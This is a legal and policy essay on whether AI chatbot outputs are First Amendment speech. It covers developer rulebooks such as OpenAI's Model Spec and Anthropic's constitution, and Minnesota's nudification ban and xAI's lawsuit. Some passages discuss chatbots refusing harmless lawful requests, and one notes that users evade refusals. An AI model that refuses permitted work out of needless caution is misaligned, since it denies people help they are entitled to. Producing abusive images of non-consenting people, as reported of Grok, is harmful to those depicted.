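Atkinson and colleagues argue that AI outputs lack the intent that speech requires. Students who wore black armbands to protest against the Vietnam War were speaking because they meant something by it, whereas a scrap of black cloth on a factory floor isn't speech. They say that intent requires sentience and self-awareness, and that a speaker must also be human. They confine the argument to large general-purpose models and make an exception for outputs that a developer deliberately directs a model to produce. They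 also note that AI companies disown the opinions in their models' outputs. Google, for instance, tells users that Gemini's suggestions don't represent the company's views. This is decent evidence that Google isn't speaking through every suggestion, though a newspaper can disown a guest column and still have a right to print it.

Their paper includes a long list of things models can't do, such as making significant innovations. The list has dated quickly, but the legal argument doesn't depend on it. Salib avoids the problem by taking no position on whether models think. He says that nobody can settle that question and that people benefit about as much from reading an interesting idea whether or not its source was conscious.

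### Whose interests a right would protect

Philosophers distinguish rights that a being has for its own sake from derivative rights, such as a company's, which protect somebody else. Brown reports that Christian List would count an AI system as an agent if it had goals and beliefs, or something like beliefs, and could act on its surroundings. But List doubts that current computers have rights for their own sake, because they lack consciousness. Other philosophers think consciousness in machines will remain uncertain for a long time, which might be a reason to grant some rights just in case.

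Even a conscious machine might have no use for a right to speak. Garvey, a legal scholar, defends speech rights for some AI systems, arguing in part that people often speak from emotion without thinking. Brown replies that people can still endorse or reject what they have said, though they often don't, and that a model probably can't. The philosophers Butlin and Viebahn go further and deny that a model can assert anything, because others can't hold it to account. They think losing users' trust harms a model no more than it harms a broken thermometer. Brown argues that a speaking machine with no interests would have nothing for a right to protect, so any right it received would exist for people's sake.

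Restricting AI outputs can affect people, mostly users, even if the outputs are nobody's speech. The philosopher Marciel argues that citizens have an interest in being well informed and in their fellow citizens being well informed. Both interests remain whether a journalist or a model wrote the answer. This moral argument doesn't necessarily favour leaving chatbots alone. It could also support a law that makes them present several sides of a controversy, if that would leave people better informed.

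The developer's interest is harder to establish. Under *Spence v. Washington* (1974), conduct counts as expression only if someone intends it to convey a message and the audience is likely to understand that message. Brown points out that if a chatbot steers a conversation away from sex, the user might not take this as a message from anyone.

### Listening and tools

Salib doesn't put AI outputs wholly outside the First Amendment. He offers two fallback categories, each with a test the government can pass more easily than strict scrutiny.

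In the first, the model is like a foreign speaker who has no rights but has American listeners. The main case is *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, the Belgian Marxist's case, which Sunstein explains by the government's power over immigration. Salib thinks the professors lost because listening gets weak protection when the speaker has none. He compares it with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case about a man accused of communist sympathies. The government lost that case, and the man had speech rights of his own because he already lived in the United States. *Pell v. Procunier* (1974) did not involve immigration. California had stopped journalists from choosing which prisoners to interview face to face. The Supreme Court held that the prisoners had no right to such interviews and accepted the state's reason for the rule, that publicity gave some prisoners disruptive influence over others.

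These cases make Salib's reading plausible, but courts usually defer to immigration and prison officials, so neither *Kleindienst* nor *Pell* shows how a court would treat an ordinary citizen using a chatbot at home. *Lamont*, the *Peking Review* case, is the obvious counterexample. Salib reads it as a case about forcing dissidents to reveal themselves, and the Court did stress that Lamont had to request his mail in writing. But it based the decision on his rights as the addressee, which suggests that receiving the magazine mattered too.

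The second fallback treats AI outputs as tools for speech, like loudspeakers or paper. People use models to proofread essays and try out ideas. Salib also imagines a performance artist who spends a month saying only what an AI tells her through an earpiece. A law that restricts such a tool faces roughly intermediate scrutiny. The law must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, must not burden much more speech than that interest requires, and must leave people other ways to communicate.

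All three accounts deny that an ordinary chatbot answer is the developer's speech. They differ over less ordinary cases and over the reader.

| Case | Salib | Austin and Levy | Atkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A social media feed that a trained algorithm selects | Leaves the question open | Not speech | Outside their argument |
| A chatbot trained to promote one message | Could be the developer's speech, but very hard to build | Not speech, since the developer can't be certain of the words | May be speech, since the developer directed it |
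| A reader who wants the chatbot's answer | Has an interest in listening, with weaker protection | Has no First Amendment claim | Has no right to receive it, but a law that stifles later human speech should face some scrutiny |

For that last case, Atkinson and colleagues propose a weak form of intermediate scrutiny. They think the government would pass a rational basis test too easily, because officials can almost always invent a reason.

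### A ban on help with making a pathogen

Suppose Congress bans publicly available models from giving step-by-step help in making a pathogen that could start an epidemic. A regulator tests each model and can block its release.

If outputs are protected speech, this law is content-based and faces strict scrutiny. Preventing an epidemic is surely a compelling interest, and Salib accepts that a very narrow ban might survive, but he doubts it would work. Users often find ways round a model's refusals, so a regulator would also want to act on milder outputs, as a sign that users could get it to produce worse ones. In his example, a regulator worried about nerve agents might also penalise instructions for tear gas or rat poison. A pathogen law would need a similar buffer, covering help with organisms that can make people ill but couldn't cause an epidemic. A court could easily find that this buffer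 is not the least restrictive means.

A court might instead apply *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets a government punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The pathogen law would be even less likely to survive this test, because the company presumably wanted its model to refuse, and the regulator would act months or years before anyone tried to make a pathogen.

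The weaker tests are far easier for the government to meet. If the public is only listening to an unprotected speaker, the government needs a genuine and legitimate reason, and preventing mass death is one. That reason would probably justify the buffer too. For the tools category, Salib relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), which upheld a zoning rule for adult cinemas. Officials had to know what a cinema showed to apply the rule, but the Supreme Court accepted that the city's purpose was to prevent crime, not to suppress the films. The purpose of a pathogen law is likewise to prevent deaths, but the law would still have to exclude ordinary biology and target material help.

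*Renton* is a strained comparison, though. The city told cinemas where they could operate, while Congress would be removing an answer from every public model. The city was also worried about crime around the cinemas, whereas a pathogen recipe is dangerous because somebody understands and follows it, which is much closer to how speech ordinarily has its effect. The listening category supports the law better, if courts accept that category.

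A narrow pathogen ban could therefore be upheld under any of these approaches except *Brandenburg*. The choice of approach matters most for the buffer. Someone who thinks developers can train models to refuse only the dangerous requests has less reason than Salib to worry about strict scrutiny.

### The governor's law without a protected speaker

The same theory has to account for the law that forbids chatbots to say anything negative about the governor, even if it is true. Under the tools category, the law almost certainly fails, because the state's interest must be unrelated to suppressing speech and this law's only purpose is to suppress it.

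The listening category is less secure, because the law in *Kleindienst* singled out communist advocacy and survived. Salib admits that if courts read the case at its broadest, they might uphold some laws aimed at a single viewpoint. But he thinks the government would need to point to a concrete harm, as it did with national security in *Kleindienst*, and couldn't rely on the opinion being offensive. He also cites *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), a case about books in school libraries, which said officials may not restrict access to information in a "narrowly partisan or political" way. A ban on criticising one politician is clearly partisan, so both fallback categories should block it, although the second depends on how courts read *Kleindienst*.

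A cleverer state could do more damage by forbidding chatbots to make false statements about any public official, fining the company for each one, and saying that it wants to prevent election fraud. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, an official who sues a newspaper over a false statement must prove that the newspaper knew it was false or recklessly ignored the risk. The rule exists because people who fear being punished for honest mistakes will also hold back true criticism. Salib thinks this reason doesn't apply when the speaker has no rights, and he expects even-handed laws against false outputs to survive legal challenges fairly easily.

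But the public would still lose true criticism. If a company faces a fine for every error, its obvious protection is to train its model not to discuss officials at all. The Supreme Court worried about this kind of self-protection in *Smith v. California*, the bookseller case. Salib's approach would stop a state from openly banning criticism of the governor, but it offers much less protection against a state that gets nearly the same result by punishing mistakes.

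Austin and Levy's theory gives the resident even less protection. If the output isn't speech, they say, neither a speaker nor a listener can invoke the First Amendment to protect it. On their reasoning, a challenge to the governor's law would need another basis. Atkinson and colleagues would let courts examine the law because it stifles what people go on to say. That should help the columnist who wants a draft attacking the governor's budget, but it is less clear that it would help the resident, who only wants to understand why a hospital closed.

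### Proving that a person wrote it

A rule that protects human writing but not machine writing requires some way to tell them apart. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?*, argues that no existing tool can do this reliably, and that people would lose privacy as a result.

Text classifiers estimate whether a passage looks like a model's work. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because it was too inaccurate, and researchers have found that such tools misclassify non-native English writers' work disproportionately often. Provenance records can show which software made or altered a file. Bot detectors look for automated behaviour, but they usually assess accounts rather than particular texts. Personhood credentials prove that an account holder is a real and unique person, but not that this person wrote anything. Branum argues that even perfect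 versions of these tools would measure the wrong thing. Under the no-speech theories, protection depends on whether somebody wrote, edited or knowingly adopted the particular words.

She imagines a state that requires a label on machine-generated election advocacy but exempts the same words if a person wrote or adopted them. In that state, a campaign volunteer told an automated agent weeks ago to promote a candidate, and the agent now writes and publishes posts that nobody reads first. A court would have to decide whether one general instruction counts as adopting every post, and who loses when the evidence is unclear. The state will often fail if it has to prove that a machine wrote the post, but requiring the speaker to prove that a person did may force anonymous writers to identify themselves.

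Branum expects officials and platforms to settle for asking whether a real person is present, a question they can answer. A state might allow only verified people to post on large platforms and call this an incidental burden on speech, as Texas did with age checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Such checks can put people's privacy at risk. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed about 70,000 images of government IDs.

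The objection doesn't apply to the pathogen law or the governor's law discussed above. Both regulate companies that offer chatbots, and nobody needs a detector to know that a chatbot's answer came from a model. Branum accepts that the problem doesn't arise when a law regulates a known provider. She also accepts that in a single lawsuit a court can often tell whether a model produced a text, because it can order the parties to produce prompts, drafts and account records. And Salib wants to regulate what models generate, not what people do with the results.

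Branum's objection is much stronger against laws about text that is already circulating, such as labelling rules or duties on platforms to remove machine-written posts. It would also matter more if many people ran open-weight models on their own computers, because no company would have records of who asked for what. Legislators could avoid most of the problem by regulating only providers, but a theory that denies protection to machine text doesn't require them to. Branum would prefer courts to ask whose rights a particular law burdens, as the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* did when she let the company assert its users' rights.

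### When the output is an act

Models increasingly work as agents, writing instructions that software carries out, such as ordering goods, moving money or running a program. When an agent buys a plane ticket, its output is still text, but nobody reads it to learn something or change their mind, so the listener argument gives little reason to protect it. The user has bought a ticket, and a law about who may buy one regulates the purchase rather than speech.

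Courts already separate what computer code expresses from what it does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which Atkinson and colleagues discuss, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court called for only intermediate scrutiny of export controls on encryption code, because the government was concerned with how the code functioned. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), another appeals court applied the same approach to a law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted material, and the government won.

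The distinction between speech and conduct applies even when the words are identical. A security student might ask a model to explain a flaw in a power plant's software and get twenty lines of code that exploit it. If an agent runs the same code against the plant, it has attacked the plant. A court could protect the explanation and still let the state punish whoever is responsible for the attack. *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) supports this. The Supreme Court upheld a longer sentence for a racially motivated beating, because a beating is conduct even when an idea inspired it.

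A legislature worried about pathogens could use the same distinction and forbid AI agents from ordering dangerous materials or operating laboratory equipment. This rule would be much easier to defend than a ban on explanations, but it would achieve less, since a person who has the explanation can order the materials themselves.

The distinction between speech and action is least useful when the action is publishing. A campaign volunteer's AI agent acts every time it posts, but the action consists of putting political advocacy in front of readers. A state couldn't avoid the First Amendment by regulating the command that sends the post, just as it couldn't censor a newspaper by regulating its delivery vans.

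## The case for leaving the limits to developers and users

Deciding whether a model's outputs are speech would settle only what a government may do. A legislature with full power to regulate chatbots could still decline to use it. Companies and, to a lesser extent, users would then still set most of the limits. There are good reasons to want this that have nothing to do with the First Amendment.

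One reason to leave the limits to developers is that they can see what those limits do. A developer can find out where its model refuses harmless requests, retrain it and check again. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public complaints, problems during development and new products among the reasons the company changes its rules. OpenAI usually writes those rules to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead of what its models already do, and legislatures rarely work that fast. Users also know things that developers and legislators don't, such as whether a scene about a nerve agent is really for a novel.

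However, expertise is a good reason to let developers build the limits but a weaker reason to let them choose what those limits are. OpenAI itself writes that models often work where no single answer is morally correct, and that intelligence alone isn't enough to decide which trade-offs to make. Engineering skill isn't enough either. An engineer can estimate how many chemistry students a filter will block by mistake, but that doesn't qualify her to decide how many blocked students are acceptable to stop one poisoner.

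A second reason is that when each company sets its own rules, a user who finds one chatbot too restrictive can switch to another. Everyone can also see what happens when a company drops a rule that its rivals thought essential. A law that imposes the same rule on every company prevents both.

The best reason is distrust of the state, which doesn't require believing that companies are wise. An official with the power to define harmful answers will eventually be tempted to include answers that harm the official, as in the law against criticising the governor. Companies have biases too, but OpenAI can't fine a competitor for having different ones. Governments are also customers and can still press a developer through contracts, as in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, but a developer can refuse a customer.

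### Who may change what

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec. Both documents rank the AI company above deployers and deployers above users, and each level can adjust only what the level above leaves open.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) assigns every rule a level of authority. Root rules are fixed for everyone, and even OpenAI can't lift one by sending the model a message. OpenAI also sets the system rules, but it can vary them between products or by the user's age. Deployers' instructions come next, then users'. Guidelines rank lowest, and the model may drop them when the context suggests it should. For example, a user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The rule against gratuitous abuse is at the user level, so a user who asks for a roast can get one, but it can't include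 slurs because the rule on hateful content is a root rule.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most rules are still defaults that deployers and users can change, including the default of approaching questions objectively. Newsroom America reports that a user or deployer can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but that the model should not guess at one from what it thinks they want to hear.

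Anthropic relies less on rules. When it announced its constitution for Claude, Anthropic argued that a model copes better with new situations if it understands the reasons for its behaviour, and that people can apply rigid rules badly in cases nobody foresaw. The constitution keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions (hard constraints) for the highest stakes. Otherwise, Claude is supposed to weigh the instructions of deployers (whom Anthropic calls operators) and users against the likely harm. It should also scrutinise requests to loosen its behaviour more than requests to be more careful.

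| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the developer | Root and system rules, for example against helping to build weapons or demeaning people for their race or religion | Hard constraints, for example against serious help with a bioweapons attack, and the company's usage policies |
| Open to the deployer | Defaults on tone, topics and point of view, and how much of this users can change | Much the same, except that a deployer can't turn Claude against its users' basic interests |
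| Open to the user | Whatever the deployer leaves open, such as a harsh roast or a one-sided essay | Whatever the deployer leaves open, such as crude language or blunter criticism |

The companies disagree about how much to leave to the model itself. OpenAI wants its models to follow the chain of command even when some people would dislike the result. It says that training them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would mean adjudicating morality "at a very broad level". Anthropic accepts more of that risk in exchange for fewer foolish refusals. OpenAI now also wants models to exercise good judgment where their instructions run out. But users can predict a model's behavior better from a rule with a stated level of authority than from a principle that Claude has to weigh.

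### An adult asks for an explicit story

Suppose a 40-year-old woman asks a chatbot for a sexually explicit short story about two invented adults, to read by herself. The case for letting users decide is strongest for requests like this, because no third party is involved and in most democracies she could legally buy a similar story in a bookshop.

The October 2025 Model Spec has a system rule against erotica and extreme gore, which neither she nor the app's maker can lift. OpenAI included an example that nearly matches her request, a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The approved answer keeps the sexual tension and leaves out the explicit part. This is hard to reconcile with the rule's exception for artistic contexts, which would seem to cover a short story. OpenAI evidently meant something narrower. If she writes the explicit scene herself, the model should agree to translate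 it or correct the grammar, because she already has the text, but it should not add explicit material of its own.

Claude's constitution leads her to a similar result, but less directly. Its only hard constraint on sexual material concerns children. Anthropic lets deployers turn on behaviour that is off by default, such as graphic violence in a fiction app, and leaves it to Claude to hold back if the user seems to be a minor. But deployers' changes must stay within Anthropic's usage policy, and the version that took effect in September 2025 prohibited sexually explicit content, which the constitution doesn't mention.

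After OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and deployers told the company that they wanted a "grown-up mode". In February 2025, OpenAI relaxed its rules on sexual and violent material in what it called a move away from "AI paternalism" (Fortune, 2025). That October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would allow erotica for verified adults. When people objected, he answered that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

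The company planned to release the feature in the first quarter of 2026, but delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from those three groups. OpenAI said it was refocusing on other products, according to TechSpot. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company also wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026 the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. So the woman's request still fails, more than two years after users first asked for the option.

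### A speech code for a billion people

More than a billion people use AI, and a handful of companies supply most of the models they use. Critics of private choice say the companies' rules therefore act as a general speech code that nobody voted for and nobody can appeal. Writers can get around such a code, but people also use chatbots to find information, and someone who gets a partial answer may never know what the model left out.

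The developers' own documents support the critics' points that the fixed rules go well beyond preventing crime and that they apply to every app built on the model. Congress could not stop a satirical magazine in the United States from printing a joke that demeans a religion. But under the October 2025 Model Spec, the magazine can't have OpenAI's model write the joke, because the rule on hateful content is a root rule with exceptions only for critical, analytical or educational uses.

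The companies also have interests of their own. One of OpenAI's three stated goals is to protect itself from legal and reputational harm. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar notes that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators. Such interests are ordinary, since newspapers worry about lawsuits too, but they are a reason to doubt that a developer's rules simply reflect what is safe or what its users want. For example, users asked for adult mode, but The Next Web reports that investors helped to stop it.

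Defenders of private choice have four replies to the objection, and each depends on conditions that don't always hold.

OpenAI gives deployers broad latitude because it trusts that any who restrict their users too much will lose them "in an open market". This is sensible, but it covers only the limits that deployers add. If OpenAI's model won't write the satirist's joke, neither will any writing app built on it, so customers gain nothing by switching between those apps. Competition can discipline developers only if a rival offers a different rule and users notice the difference and can switch without losing much. Sexual content meets these conditions fairly well. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with Grok, a rival chatbot with a "Spicy" mode and looser guardrails, and anyone who gets a refusal from one can try the other in a minute. A political slant is harder for one user to detect, which is why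 measurements of refusals across many models matter. Developers may also all adopt the same rule if they face the same laws and the same worries from investors.

Publishing a model's rules lets people tell whether a strange refusal is a mistake or a policy. OpenAI makes a good argument that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate and the model would make all the decisions. It has also released tests that compare its models' behaviour with its published rules, the Model Spec. Frazier (2026) suggests that Anthropic's constitution may give users and the public, as well as AI labs, a new way to shape these tools.

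Publishing rules restrains a developer only if those are the rules it actually uses, the model follows them, and outsiders can get a bad rule changed. OpenAI concedes that its public version may omit some details and that its models don't yet fully follow it. It encourages, but doesn't require, deployers to be open about their own rules. Shany credits Anthropic with a detailed document that covers even matters a company might rather not discuss, though he thinks its transparency could have been more meaningful. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic doesn't specify who must approve changes to it. A legislature also publishes its rules, but voters can replace the people who wrote them. Some developers do seek public input, which is a separate remedy with its own problems.

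**User settings.** If people can set their own limits, a developer has less need to impose one standard on everybody. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, and settings are the obvious way to do that. But this only works if the settings cover the output people disagree about, and there is no setting for erotica.

Many settings also depend on knowing whether a user is a child. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). In August 2026 it began to roll out ChatGPT for Teens, which, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), will enrol every under-18 the company can detect. Two months later Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested the product and found that the guardrails weren't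 working as OpenAI had promised (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026). A system that estimates age can also mistake an adult for a teenager and take away choices she is entitled to. If she has to prove her age with an identity document, she gives up some privacy to read a story. Until age checks improve, a company that offers adult settings has to accept that some children will reach them.

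Anyone who runs a downloaded open-weight model sets their own rules, which makes open weights the most complete answer to the charge of a private speech code. But users need a model good enough for the task, hardware or a hosting company, and some technical skill. A software firm can meet those conditions more easily than the woman who wants a short story. Open weights also allow more than most defenders of private choice want, since a person who intends to use the nerve agent chemistry can download the same model and set their own rules too.

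### Should users be able to remove every limit?

The argument from user choice is very strong when an output affects only the adult who asked for it. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument, under which Claude should generally lean towards respecting a person's choice when they want help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves. The October 2026 Model Spec takes a similar approach. As Mowshowitz reads it, the model should warn a person who is about to do something foolish and then let them do it.

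A developer that expects its technology to become as basic as internet infrastructure, as OpenAI does, should have a better reason than distaste for refusing lawful requests that harm nobody. It could reply that it may decline work without coercing its customers, just as a human ghostwriter may turn down erotica without wronging anyone. But the ghostwriter's refusal affects one client, who can call another writer, while a root or system rule affects everyone who uses the model and every product built on it.

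User choice also assumes that the person is in a position to choose. A man in a suicidal crisis who asks the model to stop mentioning helplines is choosing only in a limited sense, and he may regret it a week later if he survives. OpenAI makes its rule against encouraging self-harm a root rule, which users cannot turn off. That is paternalistic, but if users could turn it off by accepting the risk, the people it could hurt most would be the most tempted to do so.

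The argument from user choice does not cover outputs that harm someone who never agreed to them, because a setting would then let one person waive another's protection. If a man asks for a sexual image of his former girlfriend, his being an adult does not justify the request, because she would be harmed and has not consented. While OpenAI was exploring adult content, it promised to take a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. The same reasoning applies to a request for a stranger's home address or for taunts to use on a gay classmate.

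Some of the fixed rules are less closely connected to harm. In one pair of examples in the Model Spec, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should answer if the user merely asks, and refuse if the user mentions wanting to build the bomb. School textbooks contain the formula, and a bomber can get the answer from the model by not mentioning the plan. OpenAI's stated reason for refusing is that helping would implicitly endorse the crime. That is a reasonable concern for a company, but the refusal prevents very little harm.

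Pathogen instructions are a harder case because almost everyone who asks for them is harmless. A developer can't make an exception for a curious student, even if she endangers nobody, because the model can't distinguish her from anyone else who types the same words. Anthropic therefore has Claude imagine everyone who might send a message and choose the best response to all of them. For the most dangerous tasks, Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would do harm, which would amount to a thousand people if a billion could switch off the limit on pathogens.

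The same calculation favours allowing the adult's story. Even if many people who ask for one have bad motives, a story about two invented adults gives them little they could use against anyone. A limit that users can't remove is therefore easiest to justify when, as with pathogens but not erotica, the possible harm is grave, falls on other people, and would be harder to cause without the model's help.

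Private choice has a weakness when third parties are at risk. Competition and user settings make a developer responsive to its customers, but a woman depicted in a deepfake may not be a customer. If she isn't, she can't cancel a subscription in protest when a rival wins business by dropping the rule that protects her.

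## The case for laws that forbid harmful outputs

In February 2026, three women told a committee of the Minnesota House of Representatives that a man they knew had used AI to turn ordinary photos of them into pornography. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts their testimony. Molly Kelly was six months pregnant when she found out, and the man was her husband's best friend of 20 years. Jessica Guistolise said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and had made similar images of more than 80 other women. A software company's terms of use promise these women nothing, because they are an agreement between the company and the man who used the software.

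A law can protect people who never signed up for a product, and it can bind companies that don't want to limit what their products do. Some apps made to undress people in photos advertise with slogans like "Undress Any Girl You Want". According to material given to the committee by RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, 16 such websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary limits, or adopt them too late. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gained a one-click tool for editing pictures on the social network X. Minnesota's brief cites an estimate that users made about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images, a wider category than nudes, in the tool's first 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them were of children. Levy and Ortutay (2026) report in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* that xAI announced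 in January that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into bikinis or underwear. It also promised to block such edits in places where they are illegal, which protects nobody in places where they are legal.

Unlike a company's policy team, legislators also answer to voters. In Minnesota, 197 legislators voted for the state's nudification ban and one voted against it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). But the First Amendment exists partly to restrain popular majorities, and a legislature could pass a law against criticising the governor by the same margin. The vote is good evidence that Minnesotans wanted something done about nudification, but much weaker evidence that their legislators drafted the law well.

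### What the Minnesota law forbids

Minnesota's House File 1606 took effect on August 1, 2026. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology* describes it as the first outright state ban on nudification technology and part of a shift from punishing people who make or share deepfakes to restricting the tools they use.

Under the Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, software "nudifies" a picture or video if the result shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the person shown. The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from the state's statute on sexual crimes, which lists the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, and does not distinguish between men and women.

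The ban forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify pictures with it or nudifying pictures for them. It also forbids anyone from advertising such a service. Tools that require "technical skill", meaning substantial skill and judgment by a human creator, are exempt. The exemption covers Photoshop when a user alters a photo by hand, but not a service that undresses the person in a photo in response to one typed sentence.

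The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. According to TechSpot, xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion. That figure assumes the maximum penalty every time, which nothing in the statute rules out.

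HF 1606 has no exception for a picture whose subject agreed to it. A company can violate the law even if it didn't know about the picture or the user evaded its guardrails. The user faces no penalty under this law. If a man asks for a sexual image of his former girlfriend and gets one, only the service has broken HF 1606, though other laws may apply to him. In May 2026 legislators introduced a separate bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), to make nudifying someone a crime.

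### What the courts have decided

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, 2026. It accepted that the state has an interest in stopping people from distributing AI-generated nude images of others without their consent, but argued that the law also bans many images the Constitution protects. Two days later it asked the court to suspend the law while the case went on.

A judge deciding such a request considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that harm compares with the harm of suspending the law, and where the public interest lies. Every ruling so far has dealt with whether to suspend a law temporarily.

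| Date in 2026 | Ruling | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July 31 | District Judge Donovan Frank refuses an emergency order | xAI waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law |
| September 4 | Frank refuses a preliminary injunction | Delay, no irreparable harm, and a public interest that favours the state |
| Reported September 9 | Frank refuses to suspend the law during xAI's appeal | The same delay and lack of irreparable harm |
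| October 2 | The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspends enforcement during the appeal | None |

None of these rulings decides whether the law violates the First Amendment. The July ruling, Frank (2026), in *Order*, is two pages long and is based entirely on timing. The September ruling is longer, but according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, it did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. Frank did show some sympathy for the legislature's approach, calling the choice to target tools "a direct response to the unique harms" of the technology, as quoted by Klasfeld (2026) in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*.

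xAI had also weakened its request by complying. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota before the September ruling, and Frank found that it had not shown that its feared losses were likely to happen soon. Free speech plaintiffs often answer that losing the ability to speak is itself irreparable. Minnesota replied that the Eighth Circuit requires separate proof of such harm even in First Amendment cases, and cited a decision from earlier in 2026 in which that court had reversed an injunction for lack of it.

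The Eighth Circuit then ruled for xAI anyway. *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* (Carmenaty, 2026) reports that the order was a single sentence without reasons. Judges weigh likely success, among other things, so xAI's argument may have impressed them, but they could equally have disagreed with Frank about delay or harm. xAI had waited less than three months, whereas in February the same court refused to suspend the state's election deepfake law because the challenger had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

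The order leaves the statute on the books. News reports describe the whole law as paused, but xAI's original motion asked the court to bar enforcement only against xAI. Other companies might therefore be unwise to rely on the order. The appeal was still pending in October, and Frank has put off ruling on the state's request to dismiss the case.

The federal government has also intervened, though more cautiously than headlines suggested. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department took no side on the injunction in its August filing. The department argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

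### Tool or content?

Minnesota's first defence is that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. The company's complaint calls its image generator, Grok Imagine, a tool and describes the results as images "that users create". Minnesota accepts this description and concludes that any free speech rights belong to the users. It adds that xAI can't represent those users, because the company says it forbids them to nudify people and has sued some of them for doing so.

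xAI relies on the overbreadth doctrine, which lets a party challenge a law because of what it would do to other people's speech. Minnesota is right that xAI and someone who wants to undress a classmate have opposing interests. But xAI's claim is about different users, such as a satirist who wants a picture of a shirtless politician. The company wants to serve that user, and the law may stop it.

If the court reaches the First Amendment question, it has to choose a level of scrutiny. Minnesota argues that intermediate scrutiny applies because the law regulates what a product can do. It compares nudification software to lock picks, an analogy borrowed from *Green v. Department of Justice*, the case about breaking digital locks. Salib's category of tools for speech would lead to much the same test.

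The comparison is flawed because nobody can tell whether Grok has broken this law without looking at the picture, whereas a lock pick opens a bookshop's door whatever the books are about. Minnesota answers that a law can require some examination of speech and still be content-neutral, and that this law's purpose is to prevent abuse, not to suppress an idea. It points out that the ban protects politicians and pop stars alike. That shows the law doesn't discriminate by viewpoint, but a law can be content-based without favouring anyone's opinion. The injury also comes from what the picture depicts. Strict scrutiny, the test xAI asks for, therefore looks like the better fit.

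Courts would not necessarily strike down HF 1606 under strict scrutiny. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied that test to the state's law against sharing private sexual images without consent, and upheld the law. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit did the same with a federal child pornography law, in the case of a man who had put a girl's face on a picture of an adult having sex. Both precedents help Minnesota because they show that judges consider this kind of injury serious enough to justify a content-based law. But HF 1606 has none of the limits in the *Casillas* law, which covered only people who shared an image intentionally and knew, or should have known, that its subject did not consent, and which made exceptions for matters such as medical treatment and the public interest.

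### Does the ban cover too much?

xAI says that the ban covers pictures most people wouldn't call nude, such as a shirtless man or someone in a swimsuit. Minnesota's brief replies with a comparison. A competitive swimmer has chosen to appear in a Speedo, whereas a person photographed fully dressed has not, and software that puts the second person in a Speedo violates their dignity. This is a reasonable moral point, but it also concedes that the law covers swimwear. A family that asks for a picture of Grandpa on a beach could therefore cost the company up to $500,000.

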